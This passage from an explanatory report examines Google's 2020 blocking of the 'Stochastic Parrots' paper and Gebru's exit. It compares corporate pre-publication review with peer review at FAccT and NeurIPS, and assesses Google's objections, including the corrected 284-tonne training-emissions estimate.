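The emails also show that Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and that she wanted to agree on a date after her holiday. Google refused and chose to end her employment immediately, which it describes as accepting and expediting her resignation. Vice reports that under California law, a worker who gives a future leaving date and is then immediately dismissed counts as fired. This favours Gebru, although she had offered to negotiate a date and had not set one. Kacholia also cited Gebru's email to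 the mailing list, which would have been unnecessary if Google were only accepting a resignation.

### Who decided, and why?

Dean and Kacholia took formal responsibility for blocking the paper, which Dean called "the decision that Megan and I ultimately made". He did not name the people they had consulted or say who had first objected. Gebru said Kacholia had mentioned product leaders and others, but Gebru did not learn who they were. Simonite, writing six months later, could not establish who had really decided to suppress the paper or why. Gebru suspected certain vice-presidents but found it hard to imagine that Dean had started it.

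Outsiders also don't know whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics review. It could have qualified, since the list of sensitive topics included bias in Google's services and Google's search engine used BERT. Dean called the review "part of our regular process", while Gebru said she had never seen such a process.

Dean said Google ordered the withdrawal because the research was poor. Others also criticized the paper, including Goldberg (2021), a specialist in language software, who published his criticism in January. But researchers normally fix gaps in citations by revising. Google also offered to let the paper go ahead without its employees' names, which would not have improved the research. A company may decline to put its name on work it considers weak, but the offer suggests that Google cared at least as much about its association with the paper as about the contents.

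FAccT's acceptance is evidence against the claim that the paper was unfit to publish. According to ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, its reviews are double-blind, so authors and reviewers are not told one another's names. But newspapers around the world had printed the title by early December, before the authors expected a decision, so some reviewers may well have guessed who wrote it. Gebru had also co-founded the conference, and she and Mitchell both had roles on its programme committee. The conference requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that either of them influenced the decision, but acceptance by a journal with no ties to them would have been stronger evidence.

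Many critics suspected a commercial motive. By late 2020 Google was using language models for nearly all searches in English, and search had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a former Google employee who had helped to organise the 2018 walkout, told Vice that Google had an interest in keeping that income without making the changes its ethics researchers wanted. No published document links the order to revenue. The best evidence of a commercial motive is that product leaders apparently played a part, which is known only from Gebru's account of what Kacholia told her. The evidence against it is that most of the paper's facts were already public and that Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the risks of language models.

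Some people at Google suspected rivalry between teams. Other responsible-AI groups had closer ties to product teams, and may have felt that Gebru and her co-authors were intruding on their area of work. The September meeting fits this idea, since two of those groups attended and hers did not, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The last explanation is that managers were tired of conflict with Gebru. She had criticised the company's treatment of women within two months of joining. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document about how Google's research teams treated women. She and a colleague also hired lawyers after a man they had reported for harassment accused them of defamation. In summer 2020 she got into a heated argument on a mailing list after colleagues ignored her warning that a new text generator could produce racist and sexist language. One Google researcher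 told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and that some people avoided technical topics for fear of such arguments. Gebru thought the argument was productive. Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020) reported that her work on ethics and diversity had annoyed some people at the company, but that her manager and team supported her.

Gebru wrote to the mailing list 12 days after Kacholia's order, so her email cannot have caused the order, although older quarrels may have made managers less willing to negotiate. The email could, however, have caused her sudden removal, and Kacholia cited it. Google may therefore have had one reason for blocking the paper and another for dismissing Gebru. Gebru said, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper".

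### What followed for staff and for FAccT

Two weeks after Gebru left, her former team wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai to demand an apology, a more senior job for Gebru, and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote of Kacholia, according to a copy of the letter quoted by Fortune (2020). By March, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people had signed the public protest letter.

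Mitchell believed that racism and sexism lay behind Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a program to search her company email for notes she had kept about allegedly discriminatory incidents. Google suspended her in January. It told Fortune (2021) that an account had taken thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts. Google fired her on 19 February, saying she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell told CNN she had "no doubt" that the real reasons were her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine security rule more strictly against a critic. Outsiders can't judge without knowing how Google treated other employees who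 copied files.

Bengio left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google. David Baker, a director who had been there for 16 years, resigned in protest. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, said investigators had called in team members with little or no notice for what they described as interrogations. She asked how staff were now supposed to know "what kinds of things you can say". In February Google finished its own inquiry into Gebru's exit. Dean said he was sorry the company had not handled her exit with more sensitivity, and announced that personnel staff would review "sensitive" departures in future.

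Outside the company, nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI. Luke Stark, who researches AI's effects on society at a Canadian university, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. In May Google announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to 200, but gave no timetable or budget, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021).

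FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference shortly after Mitchell's dismissal. Google had sponsored the event every year since it began in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run the conference's sponsorship, told VentureBeat that the executive committee thought another year of Google's support would not be "in the best interests of the community". He told CNN that Gebru had taken no part in the decision.

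The suspension of Google's sponsorship was mostly symbolic. Sponsors paid into a general fund and could not choose how the organisers spent it, so Google lost publicity more than influence over papers. DeepMind, which had the same parent company, was also a sponsor and was not suspended. The organisers promised to revise their sponsorship policy for the following year.

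## How does company review differ from peer review?

Jeff Dean compared Google's internal reviews with those of academic journals. Conferences are the best comparison because computer scientists treat peer-reviewed conference papers as equal to journal articles. In August, FAccT (2026) issued the author guide for its 2027 meeting. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, sets out its rules in its *Main Track Handbook*. The table compares these rules with what reporters learned about Google's review in 2020.

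| | Company review (Google, 2020) | Peer review (FAccT and NeurIPS, current rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | Company managers | Conference organisers, guided by reviewers' expertise and preferences |
| What interest do reviewers have? | They work for the company that the findings may embarrass | The rules exclude the authors' colleagues, but reviewers may work for other companies |
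| What are the criteria? | Trade secrets, legal and reputational risk and, according to Dean, research quality | Mainly soundness, clarity, importance and originality |
| Who is anonymous? | Sometimes the reviewers, never the authors | Both |
| Is the criticism in writing? | Not always | Yes |
| May authors answer? | If managers allow it | Yes, and at FAccT many may also revise |
| Who decides? | Executives | Programme chairs, advised by senior reviewers |
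| Can the paper go elsewhere after a refusal? | Not without the company's permission | Yes |
| What record remains? | Internal emails and drafts, which the company keeps confidential | Authors receive their reviews, and NeurIPS publishes those of accepted papers |

The Google column rests on a few disputed papers.

### Who reviews, and what they look for

FAccT normally sends a paper to three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. Reviewers bid for papers they want to read, and the organisers match them by expertise. NeurIPS hides a paper from any reviewer who has shared an employer with one of its authors in the past three years. FAccT excludes anyone who is at the author's institution or has worked with the author in the past two years. These rules would disqualify everyone who takes part in a company review, because they all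 share an employer with the author.

The rules cover ties between reviewers and authors, but they don't mention the company whose product a paper tests. A Microsoft employee could in principle review a university's audit of Microsoft software, unless the employee declared a conflict or an organiser noticed it.

NeurIPS reviewers grade a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. NeurIPS tells them that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for openness about a paper's limitations and possible harm to society. A frank paragraph about harm could therefore help a paper in peer review, but the Google manager who wanted a positive tone might have objected to it.

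Company reviewers and peer reviewers can both object to missing literature. An outside reviewer might well have shared Dean's complaint about missing research in Gebru's paper. But FAccT (2026) tells its reviewers that failure to cite work from the four months before the deadline is no reason to reject a paper. Omitting older work can count against a paper, but a peer reviewer who notices will usually ask for the missing references.

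### How authors can answer

In 2026 FAccT let authors revise a paper and resubmit it to the same reviewers for the first time. According to a June blog post by its programme chairs (FAccT, 2026), the conference received 985 papers and accepted 109 in the first round. It asked for revisions to another 304, due in three and a half weeks, and then accepted 216 of them. Two-thirds of the 325 accepted papers had therefore first received a request for changes. Gebru only heard the criticism of her paper read aloud, and she had no chance to revise and resubmit it.

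NeurIPS authors can't revise their paper during review, but they can answer each reviewer in up to 10,000 characters and then discuss the paper with the reviewers online. The reviewers finish the discussion in private. FAccT allows no appeals against its final decisions, although authors can report suspected misconduct. Authors still have the objections in writing and can use them to improve the paper.

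FAccT and NeurIPS would also have refused to tell Gebru who had reviewed her paper, because both keep reviewers anonymous. Anonymity lets a junior researcher criticise a powerful one without fear of revenge. But Gebru's critics may have been her superiors, and she could not check whether they had a stake in the outcome. Conferences do some of that checking for authors through their conflict-of-interest rules.

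### What happens after a refusal

The most important difference is what authors can do with a paper after a refusal. FAccT forbids them to submit a paper to two conferences at once, but they can send it anywhere once FAccT has rejected it. They can also post a preprint, a version that nobody has peer-reviewed, without waiting for any conference. If NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors have two weeks to opt to make it public on the conference's review site, marked as rejected.

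Repeated attempts matter because so much depends on the choice of reviewers. FAccT accepted 33% of submissions in 2026. Suppose that a paper had a one-in-three chance at every conference and that the decisions were independent. Its chance of acceptance within four attempts would be:

1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 80%

In practice, decisions at different venues are not independent, since a weak paper is likely to be rejected everywhere. But one hostile or careless reviewer can rarely prevent a good paper from ever being published.

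An employer's refusal to approve a paper applies to every conference, journal and preprint server. Employees can try to change their managers' minds or leave the company, but confidentiality agreements may still bind them after they leave. A paper with outside co-authors, such as Gebru's, may still be published.

Google told Gebru to withdraw an unpublished paper, although accounts of the case often say it told her to retract the paper. Authors withdraw a submission before it is published. NeurIPS lets them do so at any point in the review, and the public rarely learns that the paper existed. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper, normally because of serious error or misconduct. ACM, the computing society that publishes FAccT's papers, can retract one if its authors broke ACM's rules. The word "retract" wrongly suggests that someone had found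 a fault in Gebru's paper serious enough to justify disowning published work.

Google offered to let the paper go ahead without its employees' names, which might be impossible today. FAccT does not let authors change the author list after the abstract deadline, and NeurIPS does not let them add or remove names after submission. A company with the same objection would have to leave its employees' names on the paper or press for a withdrawal. These rules prevent a company from hiding its part in a paper, but they could also lead it to block a paper it might otherwise have allowed.

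### What peer reviewers cannot see

Peer reviewers judge the text they receive. If company lawyers have already removed a finding, as they did with the copyrighted text in the paper on extracting training data, the reviewers can't know it existed. They may notice a gap and ask about it, but they can't tell a cut made by the company from an ordinary choice by the authors. Acceptance by a good conference is therefore evidence that what a paper says is sound, but readers can learn very little from it about what the company removed.

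Company review sometimes continues after peer review has begun, as with Google's late approvals. A company could ask for changes while the authors prepare the final version, after the peer reviewers have largely finished. NeurIPS lets authors edit even the title and abstract of an accepted paper if the changes are not substantial.

Published reviews might reveal that a company removed a result from a paper after submitting it to NeurIPS. Each reviewer starts by summarising the paper, and the conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a careful reader could notice a result that appears in a summary but not in the final version. The reviews would not reveal changes that the company made before submission.

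### The weaknesses of peer review

Peer reviewers miss errors, partly because they have little time. In 2026, 640 reviewers had to produce nearly 2,800 reviews for FAccT. The programme chairs said that some reviews lacked enough detail to help anyone, and that a few reviewers stopped responding and had to be replaced. NeurIPS asks reviewers to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who chooses 3, "fairly confident", may not have checked the mathematics carefully. Neither conference requires reviewers to read appendices or supplementary material, where an audit's detailed error rates might appear.

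Some reviewers also have company ties. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) found that 44 of 100 randomly sampled papers from EMNLP 2022, a major conference on language software, had at least one author from industry. Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from their authors, so a field with many company authors will have many company reviewers. Company employees also help organise conferences. One of the four programme chairs listed in FAccT's 2027 call for papers works at Google Research.

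Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that companies use the conference to show their commitment to ethics, and that the conference avoids political questions about who is harmed by the companies' products. At least one member of the conference's executive committee and nine members of its steering committee listed technology companies as their affiliation.

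Their main example is an audit that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its product. The researchers tested it against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. A selection process passes if the success rate of every race, sex or ethnic group is at least 80% of the most successful group's. If half of the men were selected, for example, at least 40% of the women would have to be. The researchers reported that the software met this standard.

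Pymetrics had agreed the scope of the audit in advance, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including its chief executive. The published paper disclosed both facts and stated that the company had contributed to the background, design and discussion but had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues complained that the peer reviewers, who saw an anonymous version, probably did not know who had paid for the work or that the chief executive was an author. One of the Northeastern researchers also sat on FAccT's executive committee at the time.

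Young and colleagues show that a company can pay for an audit of its own product, help write it up and get it through anonymous peer review. They do not show that the audit was wrong, or that the reviewers would have rejected it had they known of the company's role. Young and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit, which is plausible but can't be tested from a single case. They also wrote that Pymetrics later used FAccT's acceptance to advertise its product as "independently audited". But the company web page they cite is dated May 2020, months before the 2021 conference, so the advertising may have relied on the audit itself.

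The conference took some notice of these concerns. In April 2022 the members of its executive committee published their funding and interests. They all stated that they served as individuals and had received no instructions from their employers about the committee's decisions (FAccT, 2022). In July 2023 the conference listed Young and colleagues' paper among the works it had considered when reviewing its sponsorship policy (FAccT, 2023).

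### What company reviewers know that outsiders don't

Defenders of company review can fairly argue that outside experts lack some of the knowledge needed to check a paper about a commercial product. An engineer who works on a face-analysis service knows which version customers are using, what the training data contained and whether a later filter catches some of the mistakes. An outside reviewer has to rely on the authors for much of this. The Pymetrics audit also shows the value of access, because the company let the researchers see source code that it kept from everyone else.

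Insiders' knowledge is useful only if somebody can check it. Gebru's anonymous critics claimed that Google had built safeguards against the problems her paper described. If they were right, this was important, and no peer reviewer could have known it. But Gebru could neither test the claim nor cite it, because she had nothing in writing. Her critics could have sent her a document describing the safeguards, which would have improved the paper or at least given readers something to argue about.

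A company can correct facts without the power to refuse publication. Its engineers can send comments and let the authors decide what to do with them, as people do when they read a colleague's draft. If the authors ignore a valid correction, the company can publish a reply. The case for a veto is stronger for trade secrets and customers' personal data, because a later correction cannot make them secret again. This would justify a veto over those specific items, but not withdrawing a whole paper because its literature review was incomplete.

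### Researchers who refused to review Google's papers

In December 2020, days after Gebru's departure, some AI researchers announced that they would not review Google's papers until the company changed its position on her. VentureBeat reported the protest as that year's NeurIPS was beginning. Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation, so it depended heavily on reviewers' unpaid work. The protesters reasoned that if Google could suppress papers it disliked, outside experts should not lend their authority to the papers it approved.

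It is unclear how many people took part or whether any paper went without a review as a result. Double-blind review makes such a boycott difficult. Reviewers might recognise a Google paper from a preprint or from the amount of computing power involved, but NeurIPS now forbids them to try to identify authors. A boycott would also first harm individual Google researchers, some of whom had signed the letter in support of Gebru.

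The protest also showed how close the company was to the conference. Hugo Larochelle, the general chair of NeurIPS that year, led Google Brain's team in Montreal. He praised Gebru's work but did not answer VentureBeat's question about corporate influence on academic research.

### What conferences and journals can require

A conference cannot make a company publish a paper, but it can set conditions for the papers it accepts. Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (April 2021) proposed one such condition in *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community*, in response to the departures of Gebru and Mitchell. They called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. The 17 authors, who included founding editors of the new journal *AI and Ethics*, also wanted company laboratories to set up ways for staff to report wrongdoing.

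FAccT soon adopted something similar. In 2022 it required authors to name their funders and encouraged them to give more detail, which FAccT said it would make compulsory the following year. The 2023 rules, modelled on those of medical journals, asked about the role of every employer, funder or sponsor in five areas:

- the design and conduct of the study
- access to data and its collection
- the analysis and interpretation of the data
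- the preparation, review or approval of the manuscript
- the decision to submit it

FAccT offered authors sample wording for a paper whose employer's legal department had "participated in the review and approval of the manuscript". If the paper on extracting training data had included this wording, readers would have learned that Google's lawyers took part, but not what the lawyers changed.

The requirement seems to have lapsed since then. In the author guide for its 2026 conference, FAccT (2026) says authors "may" include a statement of competing interests, which covers funding and outside affiliations but not who approved the paper. The 2027 guide is the same on this point. It is unclear when and why FAccT dropped the stricter rule. Authors may have found it burdensome, and Young and colleagues noted that individual researchers often don't know all of their laboratory's funding sources.

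NeurIPS requires accepted papers to disclose third-party support for the work and any other financial ties the authors had in the past three years that might seem to have influenced it. But authors need not declare an employer already listed as their main affiliation, and the rule does not require them to say whether that employer reviewed the text. A team from a single company could therefore comply without mentioning that the company's lawyers had rewritten the conclusion.

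Conferences can enforce disclosure when they consider it important. FAccT now requires every author to state whether they used generative AI in writing the paper, even just to tidy the grammar, and it can reject a paper without review for undisclosed use. A similar statement about company review would need only a few lines to cover which departments read the paper, whether they could refuse permission, and whether they asked for changes to the findings or wording. Organisers could keep it from the reviewers to preserve anonymity and publish it with the final version, as FAccT did in 2023.

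Such a statement would depend on honesty, and the company could review the statement too. Employees might hesitate to write that a lawyer had made them delete a result, and the company might forbid it. But a specific, required question is harder to evade than an optional one, because a false answer could be grounds for retraction. Young and colleagues wanted ACM to go further and build a public register of research funding, with information from whole departments and institutions, so that less would depend on what each author chose to disclose.

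## When is a company's request to add context justified?

When Jeff Dean explained to staff why Google had blocked Gebru's paper, he said that it left out relevant research, not that any statement in it was false. According to the email that Platformer published, the paper described the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work on reducing that bias. A peer reviewer might have made the same criticisms, but an employer may have its own reasons for wanting the context and can stop the paper if the authors refuse to add it.

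### The case for asking

A figure quoted without its context can mislead readers for years. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (June 2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that an automated search for a better translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. They were writing for specialists, who would know that such searches are rare. Their lowest estimate for training a single model was 12 kilograms. In *Misinformation by Omission* (April 2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that nine still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars.

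Readers also need to know whether anyone has reduced the harm a paper reports. A customer choosing a face-analysis service in 2019 would have learned little from the error rates in *Gender Shades* alone, since Microsoft and IBM had released new versions by then.

Employees often know facts that no outside author could look up. Strubell and colleagues left the energy use of Google's own chips blank in their results because they found no public information about it.

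A company is also legally responsible for much of what its staff publish as part of their jobs. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit an employee's statement about a matter within their job as evidence against the employer. If a Google researcher writes that a model commits a privacy "breach", a claimant's lawyer may quote the sentence as Google's own admission. A university researcher who uses the word loosely does not expose Google in the same way. The company therefore has good reason to want legal terms used accurately, and replying after publication would be too late to protect it.

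### The case against

Critics can accept that some requests for context are justified. Their main complaint is that companies make these requests when a finding is unfavourable and seldom otherwise.

The history of the 284-tonne estimate offers some support. Google researchers carried out the search behind the estimate and published the resulting model, the Evolved Transformer, in 2019. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, blamed part of the overestimate on the 2019 paper because it did not report energy use or emissions. Google had let a favourable paper about a more efficient model appear without these figures about a year and a half before it faulted Gebru's paper for ignoring efficiency.

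Google also commissioned a 2023 report from the Boston Consulting Group that repeated a claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues found no calculation in it showing how results from single projects would add up to a global figure. This comparison is looser because a consultants' report may not go through the review for research papers.

Changes in tone raise a different objection, because they can alter what readers conclude without any new evidence. Replacing "dangers" with "considerations", for example, may make readers less likely to expect somebody to act.

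Staff may also find it hard to refuse a request from a senior executive, because it might not feel like a suggestion. Strubell, who took a part-time job at Google in 2020, later accused Dean and his colleague David Patterson of using their seniority to manipulate more junior researchers and protect reputations. In a Twitter thread, Strubell called early dealings with the two men "quite unnerving" and said they contributed to a decision to leave the company. Strubell kept the details private, so outsiders have only one side's summary.

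Readers might have less trust in a paragraph about rapid progress on a problem if they knew that the company responsible for the problem had requested the paragraph.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a request:

1. **Is the added matter true and relevant?** The case for context depends on this. A fact can be true and still irrelevant, for example if it concerns a different product or a harm the paper does not discuss.
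2. **Would the company ask for it if the result were favourable?** Outsiders can look for papers on the same subject that flatter the company, and check whether they contain the same kind of context.
3. **May the author decline?** An author who can decline will probably accept a good suggestion anyway, because it improves the paper.
4. **Will readers know?** A note in the acknowledgements would be enough, or a passage that the company signs.

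Added context should above all be true and relevant, since a company has no good reason to demand anything else. A true and relevant addition may be worth making even if the company's motive is selfish, provided that the author could refuse it or readers can see that it came from the company. Legal terms are a partial exception, since a company may reasonably insist on the correct term because it will be held responsible for a mistake.

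### How the energy estimate went wrong

By the comparison that Bender and colleagues drew, the 284 tonnes equalled a year's emissions from 57 average people.

Strubell and colleagues had to reconstruct the figure from published facts. Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. A full-size Transformer, the standard design at the time, needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight graphics processors. The search would therefore have taken one such machine:

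979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours

They multiplied this by the machine's power, by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the average emissions per unit of American electricity.

In April 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues) reported what the search had actually used. Most of its authors, including Dean, worked at Google. The table compares the two calculations.

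| | Strubell and colleagues, 2019 | Patterson and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One machine with 8 graphics processors | 200 Google chips |
| Running time | 274,120 hours | 6.8 days |
| Power | 1,515 watts for the machine | 208 watts per chip |
| Data-centre overhead | × 1.58 | × 1.10 |
| Energy | 656 megawatt-hours | 7.5 megawatt-hours |
| Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour | 0.43 kg | 0.43 kg |
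| Total | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The corrected total is about 88 times lower, and less than an average person emits in a year. According to Patterson and colleagues, a misunderstanding about the method accounted for a factor of 18.7. The search had trained small stand-in models to save time and scaled up only the best designs, whereas Strubell and colleagues assumed it trained full-size models throughout. Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the remaining factor of nearly five. Cleaner electricity explains almost none of the difference, since both calculations use almost the same emissions per kilowatt-hour.

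### What the authors could have known in October 2020

Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited the correction. They submitted their paper six months before Google's researchers released the correction, and presented the paper one month before the release.

Could they have spotted the mistake themselves? There were clues. Strubell and colleagues had also expressed the search as 32,623 hours on Google's hardware, which almost exactly matches the 200 chips and 6.8 days that Google later reported. If they had known that each chip drew 208 watts, they would have arrived at about 4.6 tonnes, even for an average data centre:

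32,623 hours × 0.208 kW × 1.58 × 0.43 kg ≈ 4,600 kg

They did not know this because the figure was not public. But they estimated that the same search would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's chips and $943,000 to $3.2 million on graphics processors. A specialist might have found that gap suspicious, but few people seem to have done so, since Patterson and colleagues counted more than 1,000 papers that cited the study for AI's carbon emissions.

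Google's own staff were much better placed. Three of the people who later wrote the correction, David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang, had created the Evolved Transformer. A short message from any of them in November 2020 could have let Gebru's team replace the number or add a warning. The date when anyone at Google first worked out the real figure is not public. The correction cites a message from OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever dated 4 February 2021, so data collection for it had begun by then.

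Later that month, according to Reuters, Dean told staff it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better statistics and Google's efforts to cut emissions. He may well have had this in mind in December, but in his email he complained only about missing research.

Gebru answered that Google looked bad for being so defensive about a paper that many of its peer institutions had cited. Those citations show that her team had followed normal practice, but not that the paper's estimate was correct. Strubell made a better defence, writing that Dean's figures were "technically more correct", but mainly because he had access to proprietary information, and that the original estimate was reasonable given what was public in 2019. Google's researchers largely agreed. In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues called the faulty estimates "understandable given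 the lack of access to internal information".

The correction invalidates the example but weakens the argument much less. Patterson and colleagues also estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, one of the models Gebru's team discussed, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. Gebru's team could have made the same point with a sounder number if anyone had published one in time.

Dean's complaint about missing efficiency research is harder to judge, but his word "disregarded" was too strong. In the early draft that MIT Technology Review saw, Bender and colleagues mentioned several attempts to make language models smaller and cheaper, and argued that these had not gone far enough. The published version covers compressed models such as DistilBERT, tools for measuring energy use, and advice to run experiments where electricity is clean.

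"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists GShard, a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, as an example of growth in model size, but it doesn't explain that GShard uses only about 0.25% of those parameters for each piece of text. Training GShard took 24 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3, which has fewer than a third as many parameters. The energy figures came out later, but GShard's design was public in 2020, and a sentence about it would have improved the paper.

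The context on energy was therefore true and relevant, but Google does worse on the other tests. It had not insisted on energy figures in its own paper about the search, and it gave Gebru no chance to accept or decline an addition. If the paper had never appeared, readers would have learned nothing from it.

### What companies have disclosed about energy since

Google later published useful figures. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues reported that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of the company's energy use, based on one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021. They described this as the first such figure from a very large data-centre operator. They also calculated that better model designs, chips, data centres and locations could cut the emissions from training a translation model of fixed quality by a factor of 747 in four years. They predicted that the total carbon footprint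 of training would level off and then shrink if everyone adopted these practices.

This prediction now needs context too, because *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that training impacts had grown despite such measures. It also found that frequently replacing hardware to save electricity shifts some of the harm to manufacturing. A 747-fold saving on a small model is real, but readers can't infer much about total emissions from it if companies keep training larger ones. Luccioni and colleagues cite company figures of 1,248 tonnes for Google's entire Gemma family and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's entire Llama 3 family, about 4 and 40 times the disputed estimate.

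Google also reported that emissions from its data centres rose by 13% in 2023, and cited the shift to AI. Dean told Fortune (2024) that AI was getting more than its fair share of the blame and that some clean-energy projects would not start for several years. He was again asking for context, this time in public and under his own name.

Most developers disclose much less. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By early 2025, most new models came with no information that outsiders could use to estimate either. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found emissions entries for only 2,422 of more than two million uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many uploads are small projects by individuals, so this count is weaker evidence about large companies.

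Companies that withhold such data have little basis for objecting when critics rely on estimates. Google's researchers recognised this in both their papers and urged authors to publish energy use and emissions themselves.

### The missing research on reducing bias

Arithmetic can't settle Dean's other objection, and his email did not name the research he had in mind. Relevant research did exist. In April 2020 a Google employee had described a method for reducing gender bias in Google Translate, and Patterson and colleagues cited it a year later when they discussed fairness in large models. It is not known whether Dean was thinking of this work.

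For prevention, Bender and colleagues recommended choosing and documenting training text carefully, consulting people whom the software might harm, and holding "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. But Dean had found a real gap, because they wrote very little about technical ways to reduce bias in an already trained model. The draft mentioned ways to measure such bias, but these do not reduce it.

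How much the omission mattered depends on what the missing methods had achieved. Research led by Ben Hutchinson, one of the Google authors whose names were removed from the paper, had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. A fix for gender stereotypes in translation would not show that anyone had solved this problem. The authors also doubted that existing tools could measure bias reliably, so it would be hard to confirm that any remedy worked. They could have made this argument against particular methods if a reviewer had named some.

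If researchers understand a problem well, they have probably also tried to fix it, and a survey of the subject should report their progress. VentureBeat called Dean's criticism weak because Gebru's paper "simply spotlighted well-understood problems" with models that many companies used, but that does not explain why the paper should leave out attempts to fix them.

Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was "very open" to adding references, so a specific request might have succeeded without pressure. A useful request would have named a study, the model it dealt with and the size of the improvement. Nicolas Le Roux's remark that reviewers had never checked his literature reviews suggests that Google may not have asked the same of a favourable paper, but he was describing only his own experience.

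### Softer words and a deleted finding

The edits to the paper on extracting training data are easier to judge. Replacing "concerns" with "considerations" weakens the warning and adds no true or relevant fact to make up for it. According to Carlini, the authors could not decline the edits, and readers did not know about them.

It is unclear whether the same lawyers would have toned down praise, because no example is public. Dave and Dastin reported that a manager in the recommender case asked for a positive tone, which suggests that at least one reviewer did not want neutral language for its own sake.

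Google has a better argument about the legal terms "breach" and "sensitive". But if the authors had misused them, a lawyer could have explained the mistake and suggested more exact words, such as "leak" for "breach", instead of having the terms deleted.

On copyright, the lawyers could reasonably have removed the authors' legal opinion, or added a sentence saying that the authors took no position on the law, and left in the observation that a model had reproduced copyrighted text. A claimant could still have quoted that observation against Google. But if Google removed it for that reason, the company was withholding a true and relevant fact from readers because it might prove expensive, which is the opposite of adding context.

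### A fair objection can have an unfair remedy

An objection can be correct without justifying the company's response to it. The table covers the objection and the response separately for each of the cases above. The last three rows rely on Carlini's account of the edits, and Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone.

| Objection | Merit | Remedy in proportion | What Google required |
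|---|---|---|---|
| The paper omits evidence of greater energy efficiency | Strong on the 284 tonnes, mixed on the rest | Correct the number and add a passage | Withdraw the paper or remove employees' names |
| The paper omits research on reducing bias | Some | Name the studies and ask the authors to discuss them | The same |
| Legal terms are inaccurate | Plausible | Propose exact terms | Delete the words |
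| The wording is too negative | None shown | Make a comment that authors may ignore | Use milder words |
| A finding about copyrighted text creates legal risk | The risk is real, but so is the finding | Cut the legal opinion and keep the observation | Delete the finding |

The energy estimate takes up one sentence of the published paper, and removing it would not have changed any of the paper's recommendations.

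If a manager doubted that the authors would make the changes, Google could have approved the paper on condition that they correct certain points before the final version was due. It could also have asked for a line saying that the authors spoke only for themselves.

People on both sides tend to confuse whether Dean's objections were sound with whether Google was right to block the paper. Some of Gebru's supporters dismissed the objections because Google's order was unfair. The later correction shows that a number was wrong, which is normally a reason to correct the number rather than block the paper, but her critics might conclude from it that Google was right.

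### Replying in public

Google eventually replied in public with the 2021 correction, and Fortune (2021) noted the link to Dean's dispute with Gebru. Anyone could then read the method, check the arithmetic and cite the new figure. The correction was aimed partly at Strubell's work, but Patterson and colleagues thanked Strubell for suggesting that they add data on five large models, which is why the paper includes GPT-3's 552 tonnes. They also wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had raised "several legitimate issues".

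A public reply satisfies two of the tests almost automatically, because readers know who is speaking and the original authors keep control of their text. It can still be unpleasant. Strubell welcomed the correction as normal science but objected that Dean kept bringing up the old estimate on Twitter, even when it was barely relevant. A reply may also come too late. The 284-tonne estimate had circulated for nearly two years before Google's researchers corrected it.

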